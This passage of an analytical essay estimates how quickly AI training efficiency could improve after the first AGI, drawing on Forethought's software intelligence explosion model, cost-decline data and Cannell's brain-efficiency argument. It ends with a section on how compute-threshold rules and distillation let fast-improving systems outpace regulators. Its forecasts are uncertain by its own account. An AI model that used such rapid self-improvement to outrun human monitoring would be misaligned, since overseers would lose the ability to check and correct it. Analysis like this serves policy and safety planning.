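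This dispute concerns energy efficiency, the number of operations per joule. Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude concern learning efficiency, the ability a system gains from each operation. A chip that used half as much energy per operation would make a run of 1e28 FLOP cheaper, but the run would still take 1e28 FLOP. The brain could therefore be close to the energy limit but far from the learning limit. Cannell wrote that his original post did not directly address how well the brain's software suits important tasks. Forethought separately estimates that better chips could add about two orders of magnitude with current technology, or about six near the physical limit.

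Cannell makes a separate argument about software. Evolution tested learning systems for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers then found the same general solution, neural networks that learn approximately according to the laws of probability. He concludes that a radically better approach, if one exists, must be very hard to find. In contrast to Forethought's example of the giraffe's nerve, Cannell cites the backward-facing retina of the human eye, which people often call a mistake but which he says works at least as well as the alternative.

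His argument makes it less likely that someone will suddenly replace neural networks with something many orders of magnitude better. It is weaker evidence about how far neural networks can improve. Estimates of the efficiency gain in language model training from 2012 to 2023 range from about 3,400-fold to 22,000-fold, all of it from better neural networks. Evolution also had to work with slow signals, local learning and short lives, so its repeated success with one kind of design shows mainly that the design works well under those conditions.

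Cannell estimates that human-level training takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP on graphics chips. The top of that range allows for the difficulty of running brain-like networks on these chips. If this estimate is right, a first AGI trained with 1e28 FLOP would use 100 to 10,000 times more compute than necessary, even if nothing could learn more efficiently than a brain.

### How much of the gap comes from lack of practice?

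Forethought's total starts from ASARA as its developers first train it, so it includes the inefficiency that comes from their lack of practice. They could remove that inefficiency fairly soon by tuning known methods and finding the easy improvements at the new scale.

Forethought doesn't estimate the shortfall directly, but its model can be used to estimate it. The model uses the doubling times from the two image-recognition studies, nine and 16 months, to represent progress with and without easy gains from new scales. At those rates, efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year with new scales and 1.7-fold without, so new scales contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year. A developer who had missed three years of such gains would be about 3.4-fold less efficient. This is only a rough indication, because the difference between the two studies' doubling times may not be real.

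Past cases suggest somewhat larger shortfalls. OpenAI's second Dota 2 program used a fifth as much compute as its first. At 1e24 FLOP, around the scale of the largest runs of its time, Kaplan's rule would have used 18 times as much compute as necessary. Including the figure of 1.5, these cases range from about 0.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because people remember large mistakes and rarely publish the size of small ones.

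A much larger shortfall is possible if an error grows with scale and nobody notices. Following Kaplan's rule at 1e28 FLOP, for example, would waste about three orders of magnitude of compute. But developers would pass through many intermediate scales first, and could catch the mistake at each one.

Cannell's history of video games also suggests that the shortfall would be small. Each new generation of hardware made better software possible, and the best programmers reached the hardware's limits within a few years. But game studios could test their programs on the actual machine every day, while an AGI developer may be able to afford only a few full-size runs.

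A shortfall of about one order of magnitude therefore seems a reasonable guess, with several orders possible but unlikely. For a developer, recovering even one order would be like having ten times as many chips. But if Forethought is even roughly right, one order would be only a small part of the distance to the effective limit. If the brain is close to the best possible learner and AGI's breadth accounts for most of the gap to human learning, the whole distance could be only one or two orders, and lack of practice could explain much of it.

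## How quickly could efficiency improve after the first AGI?

A new capability usually takes much less compute soon after a developer first achieves it. If the same happens with AGI, developers could soon remove the waste caused by their inexperience, and AI that does research could help them improve efficiency much further.

### The falling price of existing capabilities

ARC-AGI-1 is a test made up of visual puzzles. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle when its o3 model got a high score in December 2024 (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, *The Price of Progress*, 2025). In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The price fell nearly 6,000-fold in little more than a year.

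This case is extreme, partly because OpenAI ran o3 in an unusually expensive setting, which left a lot of room to cut costs. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also points out that developers pay for training data that looks almost identical to the questions on well-known tests, so the price of a test score can fall much faster than the price of other work.

Gundlach and colleagues measured more typical rates. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, so their figures include the cost of longer reasoning. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics or programming tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, it fell roughly half as fast.

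Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. In the top band of scores on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. The first AGI's abilities would be new, so their price might also fall unusually fast at first.

Better software accounts for only part of these price cuts. To isolate it, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After removing the effect of cheaper chips as well, the researchers found that software progress cut the cost about threefold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cites an estimate that the chips used for AI (2023) double in performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. A sevenfold price cut in one year might therefore break down as:

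3 (better software) × 1.4 (cheaper chips) × 1.7 (lower profit margins) ≈ 7

Only the first factor reduces the FLOP needed for a task. The last factor might not apply to AGI at first, because a company with no competitors would have little reason to cut its profits.

The threefold figure includes distillation among software improvements, so the compute needed for AGI could fall through a method that couldn't have helped anyone build the first one.

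Estimates for training vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. MIRI's estimate for catching up with more recent capabilities is 16- to 60-fold a year. It is based on a trend line through the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and it includes gains from post-training.

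MIRI's range may be too high as a guide to AGI, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests, and because reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run. If the first AGI took 1e28 FLOP to train, matching it with 1e27 FLOP would take 2.1 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, ten months at 16-fold and under seven months at 60-fold.

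Open models catch up with the leading ones in a few months to a year, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. In their own data, open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly had the highest scores.

The cost of running the best models has meanwhile risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers have made them larger and let them reason for longer. The developer of the first AGI could likewise use its efficiency gains to build a better system instead of a cheaper one.

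### When AI does the research

Human researchers produced most of this progress. Forethought models what might happen once ASARA takes over their work. Better software lets the same hardware do more AI research, which produces better software again. If the total compute stays fixed, software grows as follows:

growth rate of software ∝ software^(λα − β)

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. λ reduces the effect of additional labor to account for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel, and α measures how much research depends on labor rather than on compute for experiments. Forethought's median values are β = 0.25, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5.

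The returns to research, r, equal λα ÷ β, or 1.2 with these values, so software doubles 1.2 times whenever total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

With 30 workers per person, each 30 times as fast, ASARA would provide 900 times as much research labor, but research would speed up much less:

30^(0.6 × 0.5) × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

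The first factor comes from having more workers, and the second comes from faster thinking. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups of 10 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The next doubling takes about 3% less time, since 2^(0.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.97.

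The acceleration doesn't last, because Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its effective limit. The median limit is 11 years of AI progress away. Software doubles four times a year but provides only half of AI progress, so one year of AI progress equals eight doublings and the limit is 88 doublings away. Working through the steps with these values gives:

| Doublings completed | r | Months for the next doubling | Total months elapsed |
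|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 6.1 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 7.3 |

The 24 doublings equal three years of AI progress. Most of the speedup comes from the initial eightfold jump, because the later feedback shortens the doubling time by only about a quarter before it starts to lengthen again.

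Forethought also ran the model many times with different values. It found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. It warns against putting much trust in the exact numbers.

Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as having twice as many AI workers. It treats a doubling of training efficiency, which halves the compute needed for training, as two doublings of software. Software that has doubled every three months therefore corresponds to training efficiency that has doubled every six, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about 20 months. At eight times that speed, it would take two and a half months. The developers could then make up a shortfall of one order of magnitude in two and a half months, and close a gap of four orders of magnitude with human learning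 in ten.

### Are the returns above 1?

Forethought started with an estimate from image recognition, then adjusted it in several steps:

| Reason for the change | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | starting point | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | reduced by judgment | 3 |
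| Researchers get no new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limit by the time ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. The estimate depends heavily on the factor of 9/16, which comes from a doubtful comparison of two image-recognition studies. Without that factor, r would be about 3 before the last step and 2.1 after it, because the last step subtracts a tenth of r for each of three orders of magnitude of progress.

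Forethought also estimated r by counting only the compute saved when running AI, leaving out gains in capability. The result was 1 to 2, without applying the reductions for fixed compute. Multiplying by 3/4 for experiments and 9/16 for hardware scale would give about 0.4 to 0.8. Without the doubtful 9/16, the range would be 0.75 to 1.5. Whether progress accelerates may therefore depend on whether AI becomes more capable as well as needing less compute to run.

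*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats capability and efficiency as separate conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI must become able to do more research tasks and do them with less compute. Many weak researchers can't always replace a good one, but more capable AI is also of limited use if there is only enough compute to run a few copies.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of the unrounded figures give:

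r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and only the capability condition holds in another 37%. AGI can by definition do nearly all research tasks, so efficiency would be the main remaining question. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, and the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

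Other estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1:

| Field or method | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought's adjusted estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli's efficiency estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The largest uncertainty is the rate of software progress. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, twofold annual progress gives an r of 0.8, threefold gives 1.3 and tenfold gives 2.7. Epoch AI warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of the rate of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

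Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress is already accelerating itself. They added up all the ways better algorithms help researchers find more of them. The acceleration can sustain itself only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%.

They estimate that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Since coding agents arrived, the actual rise has been about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is too weak for now but growing stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure also describes AI that assists human researchers, so it is a poor guide to what would happen once AI can replace them.

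### What could slow it down?

Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That much progress would still make up the likely shortfall from lack of practice, but it would leave the first AGI far from human learning efficiency if that gap is four orders of magnitude.

The compute needed for experiments may limit how quickly efficiency improves. Hardware that completes a 1e28 FLOP training run in 100 days can do fewer than four such runs a year, or 365 runs a hundredth of the size, however many AI researchers there are. Forethought assumes that extra labor can partly substitute for scarce compute, for example through better choices about which experiments to run. Tadepalli notes that estimates range from no substitution at all to quite easy substitution. If labor can't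 substitute for compute, 900 times more labor would add almost nothing once experiments were using all the available compute.

Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments. This helps with experiments on models of a given ability, but it helps less when developers need to test methods at the largest scale their hardware allows, because those tests use the same amount of compute however good the software is.

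Retraining also takes time. At 0.375 months per doubling, software efficiency would double eight times during a three-month training run, so the AI being trained would be out of date before it was finished. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Forethought added this to its model by halving training time whenever progress became twice as fast, and the model's results barely changed.

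Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between AI generations shrinks toward zero. In practice, developers couldn't shorten training and testing below some minimum time. Progress could still be very fast before they reached that minimum, so this argument mainly limits the most extreme forecasts.

Better data could also become harder to produce. Much recent software progress may have come from better data, and human experts supplied or inspired much of that data. In a separate analysis of data limits, Forethought accepts that progress would slow once AI surpassed those experts. AI would also have to learn its own new methods without the millions of human examples that explain today's methods.

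Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each doubling took 50% longer, the first would take 0.56 months instead of 0.375, but the second would still be about 3% faster than the first. This is a fair argument if the slowdown stays constant. But if better training data keeps getting harder to make, r would fall, and progress could stop accelerating.

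Interconnects is more skeptical because AI research is messy. Researchers often find improvements by examining data and following hunches, whereas AI is best at work with a clear score. The essay also argues that progress can't sustain itself because it has depended too much on growing compute. AI has since solved open mathematical problems, but those had clear tests of success, so the solutions don't fully answer the objection about messy research.

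Earlier AI may already have found the easiest improvements. Forethought suggests that if ASARA would speed up research 30-fold, its predecessors may already have sped it up tenfold. The first AGI would then start out more efficient, with less improvement remaining. Forethought modeled this by starting the simulation with today's AI. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rose from 17% to 32%, but this version also started further from the limit and with a higher r. The increase therefore doesn't show that many easy gains would be left when ASARA arrived.

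### Do new scales help if compute stops growing?

Two parts of the case for fast improvement are in tension. If new scales of compute bring easy efficiency gains, a developer that has just reached AGI's scale should have many left to find. But if past progress depended on reaching one new scale after another, further progress should slow when compute stops growing.

In its analysis of data limits, Forethought accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an acceleration. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction of nearly half for this reason, so halving it again would double-count the effect. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 includes no such reduction, and halving it would give about 0.5.

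Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why the first effect could still be large. Methods that help at 1e32 FLOP might be useless at 1e27, so past progress may be a poor guide to how many improvements exist at a much larger scale. Large gains are also easier to notice at that scale. Even a badly built transformer would now outperform an LSTM by a wide margin, but at a small scale a researcher might have missed the difference.

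Both effects could occur in sequence, with developers first finding the easy gains at AGI's scale and progress then slowing as those gains ran out. In that case, the first tenfold efficiency gain should come much faster than the fourth. Compute would probably keep growing for at least a while after the first AGI, so new gains wouldn't run out at once.

### Could AGI fix itself within days?

One commenter predicts that the first AGI would remove most of its own waste within hours or days. This is most plausible for the compute used to run the AGI, because many improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. An AGI could choose better prompts, send easy tasks to smaller models or avoid repeating work. Eth and Davidson cite a study in which single improvements of this general kind, made after pre-training, often gave more than fivefold savings on particular tasks and occasionally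 about 100-fold.

An example shows what the hardware would allow. Suppose the first AGI has 9 trillion parameters and needs 100 attempts per task. Its developer could give it a million practice tasks, keep one successful answer to each and train it to produce those answers on the first attempt. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, generating the answers would take:

2 × 9e12 × 10,000 × 100 × 1,000,000 = 1.8e25 FLOP

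Hardware that trained the model with 1e28 FLOP in 100 days could do this in about four hours, or 11 hours if its chips were less efficient when running the model. Training on the successful answers would then take less than ten minutes.

Compute limits therefore wouldn't rule out a large efficiency gain within a day. But the developer would need a reliable way to recognize correct answers, and the model might still need many attempts on unfamiliar tasks. Testing whether the model could still handle a weeks-long project would also take more than a day.

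The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some idea of how much labor efficiency gains require. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 such gains, or 5,600 hours of work. The ASARA workers that replace a single researcher could do that much work in about six hours.

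AGI systems working on efficiency would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. The wait becomes a large problem when training takes months rather than minutes. If an AGI took 100 days to train and its developers found a way to train it with a tenth of the compute, the new run would still take ten days on the original hardware, and finding the method would take longer. When METR studied the speedrun, AI agents had made only small contributions to it.

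Companies already employ excellent researchers to make AI more efficient, and they haven't produced large savings overnight. Thousands of copies of an AGI could do more, but in hours or days they could probably make only the easiest reductions in the compute needed to run AI. Weeks or months seem more realistic for reducing training compute.

### Who could train and run AGI?

The final training run for a 1e28 FLOP model would cost about $7 billion at 2025 prices. If chips keep improving 1.4-fold per dollar each year, the cost of matching the first AGI would fall as follows:

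| Software progress per year | Years until the run costs $100 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 16× | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60× | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At the faster rates, the compute in the last column is nearly as low as that of a human lifetime of learning, about 3e24 to 4e24 FLOP. The brain is some evidence that this efficiency is possible, but AI developers may not reach it at a steady pace. The table's figures also depend on the necessary methods spreading. A company that kept its methods secret could delay its rivals, especially if it didn't let them train on its AGI's outputs.

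Running AGI could become affordable sooner. A copy that uses 1e17 FLOP/s needs about 125 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, which would cost about $250 an hour at 2025 prices. If the price fell five- to tenfold a year, it would be $25 to $50 after one year and $2.50 to $10 after two. Small companies could then afford an AGI that only the largest could use widely at first. A developer that released an open version could no longer control who used it.

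Wider access wouldn't necessarily help others catch up with the leader. In the worked example of Forethought's model, software doubles about 20 times in six months. On the same hardware, a rival six months behind would have the equivalent of about a millionth as many AI workers as the leader, unless the leader's methods leaked. Cheap copies of the first AGI could therefore spread widely while only a few groups controlled the most powerful systems.

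### Rules based on training compute

Some proposed rules would require safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Suppose a government set the threshold at 1e28 FLOP because the first AGI took that much. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 3e27 FLOP after one year and 1e27 after two to keep covering equally capable models. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the threshold would have to drop to under 2e26 FLOP after the first year.

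Under Forethought's assumptions, training efficiency would double about every 23 days after an eightfold speed-up. A regulator that revised its training-compute threshold once a year would fall far behind between revisions. Distillation would create another gap, because a small model trained on an AGI's outputs could gain much of the AGI's ability while staying below the threshold. The rule could also count the larger model's training compute, but regulators would then need to know where the small model's training data came from.

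Eth and Davidson still consider compute rules a useful start. They recommend that governments also monitor companies' research and test the most powerful systems companies use internally, because those systems could improve greatly before any public release.

A strict cap on the size of training runs might last longer than a threshold for safety tests. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on growing compute, there would be less need to also restrict research. Letting compute grow while holding back better algorithms would be harder to enforce, because larger runs make good methods easier to find. A cap would work best if it came before the first AGI, since developers could afterward use an existing AGI to train smaller ones.
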